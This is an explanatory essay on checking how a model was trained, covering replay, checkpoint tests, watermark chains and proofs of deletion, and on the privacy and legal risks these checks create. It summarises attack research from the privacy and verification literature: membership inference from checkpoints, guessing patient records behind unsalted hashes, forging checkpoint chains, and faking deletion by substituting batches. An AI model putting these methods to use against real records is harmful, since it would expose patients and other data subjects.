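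In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. Their method then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training data. They trained a new model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy. They repeated the test on two other tasks, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia) and film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB).

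| Data used to train the new model | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 passages chosen by the method | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The real training data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The chosen passages were useful substitutes for the originals but not much like them. They scored 1.07 against the real AG News data on a measure of how much two sets of texts differ in meaning, while random passages scored 1.11. Replacing the chosen passages with genuine training records lowered the score to 0.685. So the attack threatens a company that wants to keep the value of its dataset to itself more than it threatens the people the dataset describes.

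That changes if the collection being searched contains the real records. Morris and colleagues mixed the true fine-tuning data into the public text and found that the selection became more accurate, and closer to the original data, as the share of true data rose. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate the real records this way. The hospital's charts aren't on the public web, but a health regulator or an insurer might hold a database covering many of the same patients.

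A replay verifier would also have the real intermediate checkpoints. Methods that make synthetic data from a training trajectory work best with several checkpoints, but Morris and colleagues had only the first and the last, so they filled the gap by blending the two in different proportions.

### The memorization test is also a membership test

Choi and colleagues' test of declared data relies on a measure of how well the model has memorized a record d:

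M(d, W) = average loss on the set-aside records − loss on d

Both losses are computed at the same checkpoint W. The verifier then looks at how much M changed over segment i:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss on a chart falls from 3.50 to 3.10 during a segment, while the average loss on set-aside charts falls from 3.20 to 3.18. M rises from −0.30 to 0.08, so Δ is 0.38. Comparing against the set-aside charts removes the effect of the model's general improvement, which lowers the loss on nearly everything.

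In the GPT-2 run, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the records. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained for two epochs. In Pythia, a family of public language models, the pattern was clearer at 1 billion weights than at 70 million. It seemed weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

To check an honest hospital, the regulator samples the declared charts and confirms that their losses fell at the right time. If it has one woman's chart from another source, it can compute the same Δ from the same checkpoints to test whether the hospital trained on that chart. It can try every segment and look for a jump, so it doesn't need to know when the hospital would have used her chart.

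Rearranging the formula gives Δ as the drop in loss on her chart minus the average drop on the set-aside charts. This is close to an established form of membership inference, described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), that compares a record's loss under the target model with its loss under a reference model. The attacker normally has to find or train a suitable reference model, but an attacker with a series of checkpoints can use the previous one. That checkpoint is nearly ideal because it is the same model shortly before it trained on the record.

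The test is weaker against one person than as a check on a whole segment, because the check averages over many records and random variation mostly cancels out. Choi and colleagues found that most records in a segment showed a larger jump than the median set-aside record, but by definition so do half of all set-aside records. In some segments the two groups overlapped considerably, so one moderate jump is poor evidence that a particular patient was in the data. But over 50 epochs the regulator could measure 50 possible jumps, and averaging them would reduce the random variation about sevenfold if it were independent from one epoch to the next.

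The attack could also help test the hospital's actual claim. If patients who refused gave the regulator their charts, the regulator could look for the same jumps, and finding them would be evidence against the hospital. But those patients would have to disclose their records to find out whether the hospital had misused them.

### What earlier checkpoints add to the final model

Membership inference is harder with only the final model. A low loss on a record may mean that the model trained on it, or just that the record is easy to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that loss-based attacks largely fail on pretrained language models but remain workable after fine-tuning.

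Earlier checkpoints help separate memorized records from easy ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, looked at pictures on which an image classifier ended up with a very low loss. Pictures outside the training data had mostly been easy all along, while those in the training data had started with higher losses that came down gradually. A verifier with the real checkpoints can measure these losses directly. The attackers didn't have them, so they trained a copy of the model to imitate its outputs and used the copy's checkpoints instead. They identified 5.3% of the training pictures in one dataset while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others, which was at least six times the detection rate of the attacks they compared it with.

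Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, used real checkpoints to improve membership attacks. The strongest such attacks train tens or hundreds of extra models without the target record, to learn what the target's score would be if the model had never seen it. Rita and colleagues estimate this score from similar pictures instead. A very similar picture also gets a better score if the model has memorized the target, so they score the similar pictures at an early checkpoint, before much memorization has taken place, and the target at the final one. This consistently improved their attacks, helping most when the early checkpoint came from the first epochs and less when it came from later ones.

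Rita and colleagues note that an outside attacker rarely has early checkpoints, and they suggest the method for a company's internal audits. A replay verifier, however, is an outsider who does have early checkpoints. The experiments favoured the attacker because they used small image classifiers and gave the target pictures wrong labels, which forces a model to memorize them. Correctly labelled records in a large language model would probably be harder to detect.

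For a fine-tuned language model, the starting and final checkpoints may be enough to tell whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs no extra training. It runs the text once through both the fine-tuned model and the original, and focuses on the places where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning has usually still made the correct token more likely there. Where the first guess is right, both models tend to give the correct token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model can't protect itself by withholding the starting checkpoint, because anyone can download it.

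### Guessing a hashed record

Unsalted hashes can reveal records too, because anyone who guesses a record can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Suppose a short record contains a date of birth, sex, blood type and whether the patient developed sepsis. With 36,525 dates in a century, two sexes, eight blood types and two outcomes, there are about 1.2 million possible records. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds. An insurer that already knows everything except the outcome has only two possible records to check.

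A long free-text chart is much harder to guess, and the guess has to be exact, down to the last space. But someone who has a copy of the chart can still confirm that it was in the dataset. A newspaper could check for its own articles in the same way, if the trainer hadn't reformatted them.

Hashing a whole batch as one file makes guessing much harder, because the attacker has to get every record right at once. For a batch of 100 of the short records above, the number of possibilities has more than 600 digits. This protection weakens as the verifier reads more of the data. After many replays it might know 92 of the 100 records, which still leaves too many possibilities to try for the other eight. If it knows 99, it needs at most 1.2 million guesses to find the last one.

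Choi and colleagues' protocol combines the hashes of all the records into one number. If the trainer publishes only that number, an attacker would have to guess the entire dataset. But a verifier who wants to recompute it without reading the records needs the individual hashes, and can then test guesses one record at a time. The random number in the formula doesn't prevent this, because the trainer adds it only after hashing the records.

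A Merkle tree has a similar weak point. To prove that one chart belongs to the collection, the hospital reveals some neighbouring hashes. The lowest of these is the hash of another patient's chart, so the regulator can try to guess what that chart contains and check each guess against the hash.

A hiding commitment, which adds a secret random salt to each chart before hashing, prevents all of these attacks. With a 256-bit salt, even an attacker who guesses the chart correctly has to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts, or about 10⁷⁷, to confirm it. Each chart needs its own salt because the hospital has to reveal the salt when it opens a chart, and revealing a shared salt would expose the other charts to guessing.

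Salting matters more when the verifier also has checkpoints. Suppose a gradient attack recovers a 16-token note with one token wrong, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The verifier can try every token in every position, which takes 800,000 guesses, and identify the exact wording by finding the guess that matches an unsalted hash. With a salted hash, the verifier can't tell which version is right, but it still has the other 15 tokens.

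## Who is exposed, to whom, and what does the law say?

A replay check can cause three kinds of loss. Someone may learn something that harms a person described in the records, as when an insurer finds out that a patient had sepsis. The trainer may lose trade secrets, such as a dataset that took years to assemble or the weights of its model. And the verifier holds a copy that somebody could steal, even if nobody there has read it.

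These losses don't always occur together. If the regulator's software replays the hospital's training and no employee opens a chart, the patients lose little privacy during the replay. But their charts are now stored in two places, and a thief could steal them from either one.

### Who learns what

The losses fall differently depending on who had the data and the weights before the check began.

| Arrangement | Who has the data beforehand | What the replay newly discloses | Main losses |
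|---|---|---|---|
| A trainer with private data faces an outside auditor | The trainer | Records, checkpoints and settings, to the auditor | All three kinds |
| A customer sends data to hired workers and checks their work | The customer and the workers | No new records to the customer, but records to anyone it hires to check | Harm to people in the data, extra copies |
| A data trust checks a developer that licenses its data | The trust and the developer | Checkpoints and settings, to the trust | The developer's trade secrets |
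| Any peer in an open network may replay | Whoever published the task, and the workers | Records and checkpoints, to strangers | All three kinds, with no way to recall the copies |

An outside auditor learns the most, and trainers have several reasons to refuse one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the cost of putting a dataset together, the risk of leaking intellectual property and, in some cases, the risk of revealing that the developer knowingly trained on illegally collected data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that even an honest publisher may want to keep its training data secret, so a refusal isn't evidence of guilt. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, auditors have typically been for-profit organisations paid by the companies they audit. A trainer may be more willing to open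 its records to a firm it pays, but everyone else then has less reason to believe the result.

A customer who hires workers to train a model takes the main privacy risk when it sends them its data, before any verification. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, an education start-up has to send its teaching material to the company that adapts the model. If the start-up then replays some of the training itself, it sees no new records, but it can't tell whether the workers kept a copy of the material, because copying leaves no trace in the weights.

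When a data trust verifies training, the trainer's secrets are more exposed than the records, which the trust already holds. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public body that would collect material from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Developers would promise to train on nothing else. To check this, the trust would ask for a proof-of-learning and replay selected segments of the training, using its own copy of the records. It would also check that the initial weights looked random, because a developer could otherwise start from a model it had already trained on its own data.

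Since the trust already has the records, it would learn nothing new about an honest developer's data from attacks that recover text from checkpoints. But the developer has to reveal its weights to the trust, and encryption can't prevent this because the trust must decrypt them to run the replay. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could run the replay secretly in-house or use outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. A trust that served every large developer would hold the weights of many competing models, which would make it an attractive target.

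Each developer would also have a copy of the trust's data, and the trust could do little to prevent a leak beyond threatening penalties. Chan and colleagues suggest marking the copies so that the trust can trace a leak to its source. The danger to individuals would grow if the trust took in private material. One option in the proposal is for governments to make technology companies hand over their users' data. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government might press the trust to release data for an intelligence service's model, despite the privacy risks.

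In an open network, the data owner doesn't choose the verifiers. *SEDULity* lets each verifier download the whole training set when it joins. A contract can require a named auditor to delete its copy and pay damages for a leak, but if strangers in an open network leak the data, the owner may have nobody to sue.

### When the trainer may hand over personal data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, covers the hospital's charts. Its Article 5 lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later uses incompatible with those purposes. It also limits the data to what the purpose requires (data minimisation). For a replay, that suggests opening the fewest segments that will test the claim.

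Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. By that standard, a replay is hard to justify when a method that hides the records could verify the same claim.

The hospital also needs a lawful basis for the disclosure under Article 6 of the GDPR. Disclosure to a regulator can usually rest on a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Both must be based on legislation, which Article 6(3) allows to specify who may receive the data and for what purposes. There may be no such legislation for a private auditor working for a customer. The hospital would then have to ask the patients for consent, or argue that its legitimate interest in proving its claim outweighs their interests. That argument is hard to make after promising them that nobody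 outside would read their charts. Disclosing health records also requires one of the grounds in Article 9, such as explicit consent or use in a legal claim.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some regulators the legislation they need. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product rules) get full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, where relevant and only as far as their tasks require. The hospital's sepsis predictor would probably count as high-risk, because EU law treats most diagnostic software as a medical device. Access may be remote, subject to security safeguards, so a regulator could work on the hospital's own machines without taking a copy of the charts.

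Under the same article, authorities can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have found checks based on the data and documents insufficient. So inspectors can get patients' records more easily than the developer's code.

A replay also needs checkpoints and optimizer states. *Article 74* doesn't mention these, so a regulator would probably have to seek them under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product inspections, whose powers remain available. The enforcement rules have been changing. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 74* refers readers to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* lists four new articles on the AI Office, a Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

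Officials who receive records also have duties. Under Article 77 of the Act, for example, authorities that protect fundamental rights must follow the confidentiality rules of Article 78 for any information they obtain. These rules bind the officials, but their copy of the records still needs to be secured against theft.

### Keeping the records, and deleting them

A transcript can be fully replayed only while the trainer still has the records. A dispute over a model may begin years after its training, so a trainer that wants to be ready for one has to keep everything the model was trained on. But Article 5 of the GDPR lets organisations keep data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and the Data Protection Commission says this period should be a strict minimum.

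Article 17 of the GDPR also gives individuals a right to have their data deleted when, for example, it is no longer needed for its original purpose, or when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using it. The hospital relied on consent, so any patient may withdraw it. The exceptions listed in the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include legal obligations, public health and legal claims. These might cover a hospital that is already facing an audit or a lawsuit, but it is less clear that they cover one that keeps every chart in case somebody asks for it.

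Under Article 19, the hospital must also tell everyone who received the chart about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The hospital can easily tell one regulator, but it may find it impossible to tell every peer that once downloaded the dataset.

Deleting one chart changes the replay of every training step that used it. Suppose a batch has four charts, whose gradients for one weight are 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.5. Without the first chart it is 0.4, so the replay moves the weight a fifth less than the original training did and doesn't reproduce the next checkpoint.

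In a run of 50 epochs with 400 steps each, one patient's chart appears in 50 of the 20,000 steps. But if 200 of the 40,000 patients (0.5%) ask for deletion, about 39% of the steps will be missing at least one chart. If the hospital saved a checkpoint every ten steps, over 99% of the segments between checkpoints will be missing at least one. A verifier could loosen its tolerance to allow for the missing charts, but this would also help a dishonest trainer, who could then blame deletions for segments it had faked.

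Choi and colleagues' protocol derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the hashes of all the records. The verifier can recompute both after a deletion only if the hospital keeps the deleted chart's hash. If that hash is unsalted, someone could use it to confirm a guess about the patient.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a training system that can remove records and still produce an exactly repeatable result. During training, the system logs the identifiers of the records in each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. When someone asks for their record to be deleted, the trainer goes back to the last checkpoint before the model first used it and reruns everything after that point. The system replaces the deleted record with a zero-weight dummy so the other records keep their positions.

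X tested this on language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Each rerun used a data store without the deleted records, and its weights matched, bit for bit, those from a separate run that applied the same rule to the original store. When X instead regrouped the remaining records into full batches, the weights differed. "The model trained without this patient" therefore doesn't describe a single set of weights, so a verifier has to know which rule the trainer followed.

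Reruns can take nearly as long as the original training. If m deleted records lie at random places in a single-epoch run, the earliest is on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the trainer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. When X deleted a random 5% of the records from the largest model's data, the rerun took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. The hospital would have to repeat about 99% of its training to delete even one chart, because it uses every chart in the first of its 50 epochs.

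The rerun gives the hospital a new model with a replayable transcript, but nobody can fully replay the old model's training any more, even if other hospitals still use that model. X also warns that the log keeps the identifiers of deleted records, which may themselves identify people, and that copies of the records may survive in backups and caches.

### Proving that a record is gone

A patient who asks a hospital to delete her chart from its training data may want proof. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for checking deletion, notes that the owner of the data may act as the auditor. The simplest check would be for the hospital to give her the retrained model and the remaining dataset so that she could repeat the training. She would then have every other patient's chart, and she still couldn't be sure that the hospital had stopped using hers.

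Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient. A hospital that doesn't want to retrain can find each step in its original transcript that used her chart, then search the other charts for a batch that gives almost the same update. It lists the substitute batch in the transcript and leaves the checkpoints unchanged. A replay of the edited transcript stays within the tolerance, so the same model now appears never to have been trained on her chart. This is easier than forging a proof-of-learning for a stolen model, because the hospital already has a full set of genuine checkpoints and needs to fake only the steps that used her chart.

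Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the checkpoints leading to them can prove that a record was unused. A trainer can show at most that it ran a particular deletion procedure. Bit-exact replay should make it much harder to find substitute data that produces the same updates, since the updates would have to match in every digit.

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues designed a protocol for proving that a trainer followed the agreed procedure. After every change, the trainer publishes a commitment to its current model and dataset, with a cryptographic proof that it produced them from the previous ones using the agreed training or deletion algorithm. If a hospital deletes a patient's chart, the patient also gets a proof that the new dataset doesn't contain it. Because the proofs form a chain, the hospital can't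 prove that it deleted the chart and then quietly put it back in the next round of training. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried the protocol on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a trainer who proves it followed the algorithm may still be free to choose the batches, so it could retrain on ones that imitate the effect of the deleted record. *ZK-APEX* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing proofs and adds that proving a full retraining takes too much computation to be practical. Wang and colleagues select the batches with random numbers that anyone can verify and the trainer can't manipulate. Random selection doesn't help if another record is nearly identical to the deleted one, because that record has almost the same effect in any batch. So they also make the trainer prove how closely other records'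 updates resemble the deleted record's, which lets the verifier flag suspicious cases.

The method also hides which records people have asked to delete, and how many. It keeps the committed dataset unchanged and uses hidden bits to switch records off during retraining. This saves computation, but it suggests that the trainer still stores the deleted record. Even a perfect proof of retraining shows only what went into one computation, not whether a copy of a chart remains on a backup disk.

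### The bank's dilemma

Sometimes the data provider, rather than the trainer, has something to prove. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes a bank that licenses customer data to a financial technology company for credit scoring. After a data breach, the bank suspects that the company has trained a model on customer records without permission. To convince an auditor, the bank has to show that its records are in the company's training data, which means disclosing the records it wants to protect.

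The bank may not have to disclose all of its customers' records. Suppose it has a million customers and the company misused the records of 100,000. If the bank shows the auditor the records of 44 customers chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is among the 100,000. If the company misused the records of only 100 customers, the bank would have to disclose the records of about 45,000 for the same chance.

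Either way, the auditor has to look for these customers in the company's entire training data, which may describe many people who have nothing to do with the bank. It also has to check, perhaps by replay, that the company really trained on this data. A match doesn't prove misuse, because the bank may have licensed that record, or the customer may have applied to both firms for credit and given the same details.

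Sharma argues that Article 5 of the GDPR makes the bank's position nearly impossible. On this reading, the accountability principle requires the bank to be able to demonstrate the misuse, but purpose limitation forbids it from disclosing the records for a new purpose. Giving the dataset to a court, an auditor or an expert would therefore breach at least one duty.

This probably overstates the legal conflict. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate its own compliance, not to prove that someone else broke the rules. Article 17 also lets organisations keep personal data for legal claims, so a court could probably receive the records it needed. But customers whose records may already have been stolen would still have to accept another copy.

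The scenario is hypothetical, but Sharma points to real breaches at financial companies. In 2017, Equifax disclosed a breach that had exposed the data of 148 million people. In 2019, a flaw at First American exposed about 885 million mortgage records to anyone who changed a digit in a web address. Neither breach happened through a verifier, and Sharma doesn't report that anyone trained a model on the exposed data. Experiments with replay haven't measured how often verifiers leak private records either. Jia and colleagues and Choi and colleagues, for example, used public pictures and web text. The concern about the verifier's copy therefore rests on what has happened to other large stores of personal data.

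The bank could avoid disclosing anything by testing the company's model for signs of its customers' records. Sharma rejects this kind of test, called membership inference, as legal evidence because it gives only a score, and establishing its false-alarm rate requires a comparison model trained without the record being tested. Hidden marks in the data would help only if the bank had added them before the theft. Sharma instead proposes a cryptographic protocol that lets the auditor identify which training records came from the bank without revealing their contents.

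## Can training be checked without handing over the records?

A trainer that won't release its records for a replay can give the verifier other evidence of training to test, such as the checkpoints. Or it can replay steps on its own machines and convince the verifier that it did so honestly. Researchers developed the first approach for disputes over stolen models, so it tests who trained a model and provides little evidence of which data went into it.

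### Do the checkpoints look like real training?

*Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove ownership without showing any training data. The owner hands over the chain of checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier tests it for six properties that genuine training produces on its own. A thief who has only the final weights must invent the rest of the chain. The paper argues that an invented chain with all six properties is hard to produce without actually training a model.

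One of the six is the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which should be small in a genuine run. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, describe a similar set of tests, and they credit the first one below to the 2023 scheme:

- In each layer, the starting weights follow the distribution that random initialisation would produce. They should also be independent of one another. A thief who starts the chain close to the stolen model will probably fail this test.
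- The starting weights lie closer to the final weights than a fresh random draw does, because training leaves a trace of where it began. If fresh draws lie 10 units from the final model on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true start must lie within 9.5 units. A fresh draw would pass about once in ten million tries.
- Neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than a fixed amount.

These tests need only the weights. If a chain passes, its owner probably did train the model. The hospital could pass all of them after training on the charts of patients who refused, because it would still have trained the model.

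The verifier also receives every checkpoint. The 2023 scheme has the trainer save one per epoch, which is too far apart to reveal a single step's gradient but still allows membership inference. (Xie and colleagues hide the checkpoints too, with zero-knowledge proofs that the tests came out right.)

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, defeated the 2023 scheme by forging a chain of checkpoints backwards. The forger starts with the stolen model and trains it on images with some wrong labels, which gradually makes it less accurate. An extra term in the loss pulls the weights towards the owner's original starting weights. Once the weights get there, the forger reverses the list of checkpoints, so that it appears to lead from a random start to the finished model. Strengthening the extra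 term shortens the process, so the forgery can take less computation than honest training.

The experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a public set of small pictures in ten classes. The honest and forged chains had the same values on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was 0.021 for the honest chain and 0.019 for the forged one. The scheme expects the honest chain to have the smaller value, so this comparison favoured the forged chain.

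That was a single comparison, and the forger had advantages that the 2023 scheme's designers had assumed a thief would lack. They assumed that a thief would have at most about a tenth as much data as the owner and wouldn't know the starting weights. Chang and colleagues gave the forger all the training data and the owner's random seed, and saved a checkpoint only every five epochs. They point out that many owners train on public data, which a thief can also download. Someone who steals the hospital's model is unlikely to have its charts, so the original assumption may suit private data better. The scheme still relies on observed regularities in training, and there is no proof that a cleverer forger couldn't reproduce them.

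### Building substitute data from the checkpoints

Chang and colleagues designed a replacement that also works without the training data. The trainer submits its checkpoints and its training programs, and the verifier then does the following:

1. It checks that the submission is complete and that the starting weights are genuine, much as in proof-of-learning.
2. It makes up a small set of synthetic pictures. It loads a checkpoint from somewhere in the run, trains it for a while on these pictures with the trainer's own program, and measures how far the result lies from the trainer's later checkpoint. It then adjusts the pictures to shrink that distance and moves on to another stretch of the run. The experiments used 300 such rounds.
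3. It trains several new models on the finished pictures, each from different starting weights, and measures their average accuracy on real test pictures.

If several parties claim the same model, the verifier awards it to the one whose checkpoints led to the highest accuracy.

The second step borrows a technique called trajectory matching from dataset distillation, which tries to compress a large dataset into a small one that trains a model almost as well. In symbols, the verifier looks for the synthetic set S that minimises

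distance(W′ᵢ₊ₖ(S), Wᵢ₊ₖ)

Here Wᵢ₊ₖ is the trainer's checkpoint at the end of the stretch, and W′ᵢ₊ₖ(S) is what the verifier gets by starting from Wᵢ and training on S.

The reasoning is that honest checkpoints contain more information about the training data than forged ones do. Information theory measures this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the data D reduces uncertainty about the trajectory T:

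I(D; T) = H(T) − H(T | D)

H is the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a training step could use any of eight equally likely batches, and each would move the weights differently. The update then has 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the batch removes all of it, ignoring rounding errors, so the mutual information is 3 bits. But suppose a forger's program moves the weights so strongly towards the stolen model that all eight batches give practically the same update. Knowing the batch then removes no uncertainty about the update, so the mutual information is zero.

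Chang and colleagues prove that a forger who tampers with the training program always ends up with less mutual information than an honest trainer, under two assumptions. The first is that the forger can't reach the stolen weights with less computation than honest training takes unless its program uses those weights. The second is that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than calculating one update. Other forgers leave the program alone and invent checkpoints. There may then be no realistic data that would lead from one checkpoint to the next, so the verifier's synthetic pictures should come out badly too.

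Nobody can measure mutual information directly for a network with many weights, so the verifier measures how well it can recover useful data from the checkpoints.

An honest trainer passes the test because its checkpoints reveal a lot about its data. If the hospital blurred its checkpoints to protect its patients, the verifier would recover worse data from them, and the hospital would look more like a forger.

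### How well does it work?

Chang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with three sizes of image classifier. They forged seven training records for each, using four kinds of attack. Besides the backward forgery, these were:

- training with an extra pull towards the stolen model;
- random moves towards it that are small enough to pass for rounding error;
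- checkpoints on a straight line between the starting weights and the stolen ones.

The table compares the true owner with the most successful forger. Each figure is the accuracy reached with the owner's checkpoints divided by the accuracy reached with the forger's, so the verifier picks the right party only if the figure is above 1.

| Pictures and model | 100 synthetic pictures | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
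| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.54 | 1.19 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.87 | 1.07 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.94 | 1.09 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | training failed | 1.26 | 1.41 |

(For ResNet18 with 1,000 pictures, another table in the paper implies 1.16 instead of 1.30.)

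The verifier always identified the owner when it had enough synthetic pictures, but with 100 it usually chose a forger. The margin was sometimes small, as a ratio of 1.07 could mean 32% accuracy against 30%. The forger who trained with an extra pull was usually the hardest to detect, because this method is the closest to honest training. The straight-line forgery was much easier to detect, with ratios of up to 10.8.

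The results improved with larger models and harder images, which is encouraging for commercial use. But the paper doesn't test language models, and most trajectory-matching methods are for images. Chang and colleagues warn that models with very many weights could require a lot of computation.

The method compares rival claims, so it sets no threshold for a trainer with no rival to meet. If the real owner never comes forward, the method favors the best forgery. It also can't test the hospital's claim about consent, because genuine training on forbidden charts would produce checkpoints just as rich in information as training on permitted ones. The regulator would also need some real charts of its own for the accuracy test.

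### Do the synthetic records resemble the real ones?

Chang and colleagues treat the training data as private if it isn't sent to the verifier, which they assume is honest. They didn't measure how closely their synthetic pictures resemble the training pictures.

There is some reason to expect the 500 substitute pictures to look little like the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Each replaces about a hundred real pictures, so it is probably a blend of many. The passages that Morris and colleagues chose as substitutes for a model's training data also hardly resembled the originals.

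However, by Chang and colleagues' own argument, the best possible synthetic set for an honest trainer is the real training data. They also say larger sets give better results because a larger set has to extract more detailed information about the data from the trajectory. So the changes that make the test more reliable also bring it closer to reconstructing the training data. The danger is greatest for small datasets. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on 300 letters and the verifier creates 300 synthetic ones, each real letter could have a close synthetic counterpart.

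The verifier could already work out anything in the synthetic records from the checkpoints. But the records are easier to share than checkpoints, and a court might attach them to its judgment, believing they are harmless. Before it did so, the trainer would need to compare them with the real records, because no one else can.

### A chain of watermarks

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the replay with a series of watermarks. A watermark here is a string of bits hidden in a model's weights. In a simple version, chosen weights are positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. If those weights are 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.04, the watermark is 1011. Only someone who knows which weights to look at can read it.

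Owners have long put a single watermark in a finished model. PoLO puts a new one in each segment of training and derives it from the model at the end of the previous segment:

1. The verifier gives the trainer a secret random number, μ.
2. The trainer hashes the last checkpoint together with the segment's number, μ and its own identity: h = H(Wₓ₋₁, x, μ, id). The hash h determines the bits of the next watermark, the weights that will carry it and the key for reading it.
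3. The trainer carries on training, with an extra term in the loss that pushes the chosen weights towards the watermark. The segment ends when at least 99% of the bits are readable, which took between one and three epochs in the experiments.
4. The trainer adds random noise to some of the other weights, saves the checkpoint and hashes it to get the next watermark.

To check a segment, the verifier asks for the checkpoints at its start and end. It hashes the first to compute the expected watermark and reads the actual watermark from the second. It accepts if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on public test data. With a watermark of 2,048 bits, an unrelated model would match about 50%, give or take one or two percentage points, so it would practically never reach 70%. The verifier can then work backwards through earlier segments. Changing one checkpoint changes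 every later watermark, so a forger can't replace just one checkpoint.

### What PoLO costs and what it proves

Making the proof takes little extra time. For AlexNet, a small image classifier, Deng and colleagues report that it added 20 seconds to a training run of about 970 seconds. Checking all the watermarks took 83 seconds, compared with 892 seconds for replaying the whole run. For VGG16, a larger model, checking took under six minutes, while replaying took almost seven hours. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, checking took less than a minute and replaying took 77 minutes.

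The paper reports that checking takes 1.5% to 10% as much computation as training, but its own timings reach nearly 20% for AlexNet with the shortest watermark. Shorter watermarks take less training to embed, so there are more segments to check. A full replay is also a favorable baseline for PoLO, because Jia and colleagues' check of the largest updates takes less computation than PoLO does at any of these percentages. PoLO's advantage over that check is that the verifier sees no records.

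Deng and colleagues measured security by how long a forgery took and how much accuracy the model lost. One attack retrained the model at every checkpoint to replace the owner's watermark with the thief's. This always took longer than honest training, and for VGG16 it took about four and a half times as long. The owner's watermark usually remained readable, but in 4 of the 24 tests the match fell below 70%, so the verifier would no longer have recognised it. A second attack overwrote weights. It took minutes at most but made the models much less accurate. AlexNet's accuracy, for example, fell from 89% to 48%.

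The large amount of computation needed to forge the watermarks deters a thief who wants to save on training, and PoLO assumes a marketplace that won't list models without a valid watermark. It doesn't deter a hospital that wants to hide which charts it used, because the hospital could train on the forbidden charts and add every watermark honestly. The verifier never checks that a particular batch led from one checkpoint to the next, so the chain is evidence only of the training effort and the trainer's identity.

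### Is noise enough to protect the checkpoints?

PoLO's privacy argument is that the verifier receives no records and that noise hides what the checkpoints would otherwise reveal. To test the noise, Deng and colleagues trained a network to guess a model's training pictures from its weights. The network learned from other models that they had trained on similar data. They scored the guesses for similarity to the real pictures, with 1 meaning identical. The score for CIFAR-10 was 0.49 without noise and fell to 0.39, 0.26 and 0.06 as they added more. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

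This attack used one released checkpoint, whereas a PoLO verifier gets at least two consecutive ones and can ask for the whole chain. The test also measured reconstruction but not membership inference, which is easier and can use differences in loss between checkpoints. PoLO's checkpoints have to stay accurate enough to pass the verifier's test, and noise mild enough to preserve accuracy probably preserves much of those differences too.

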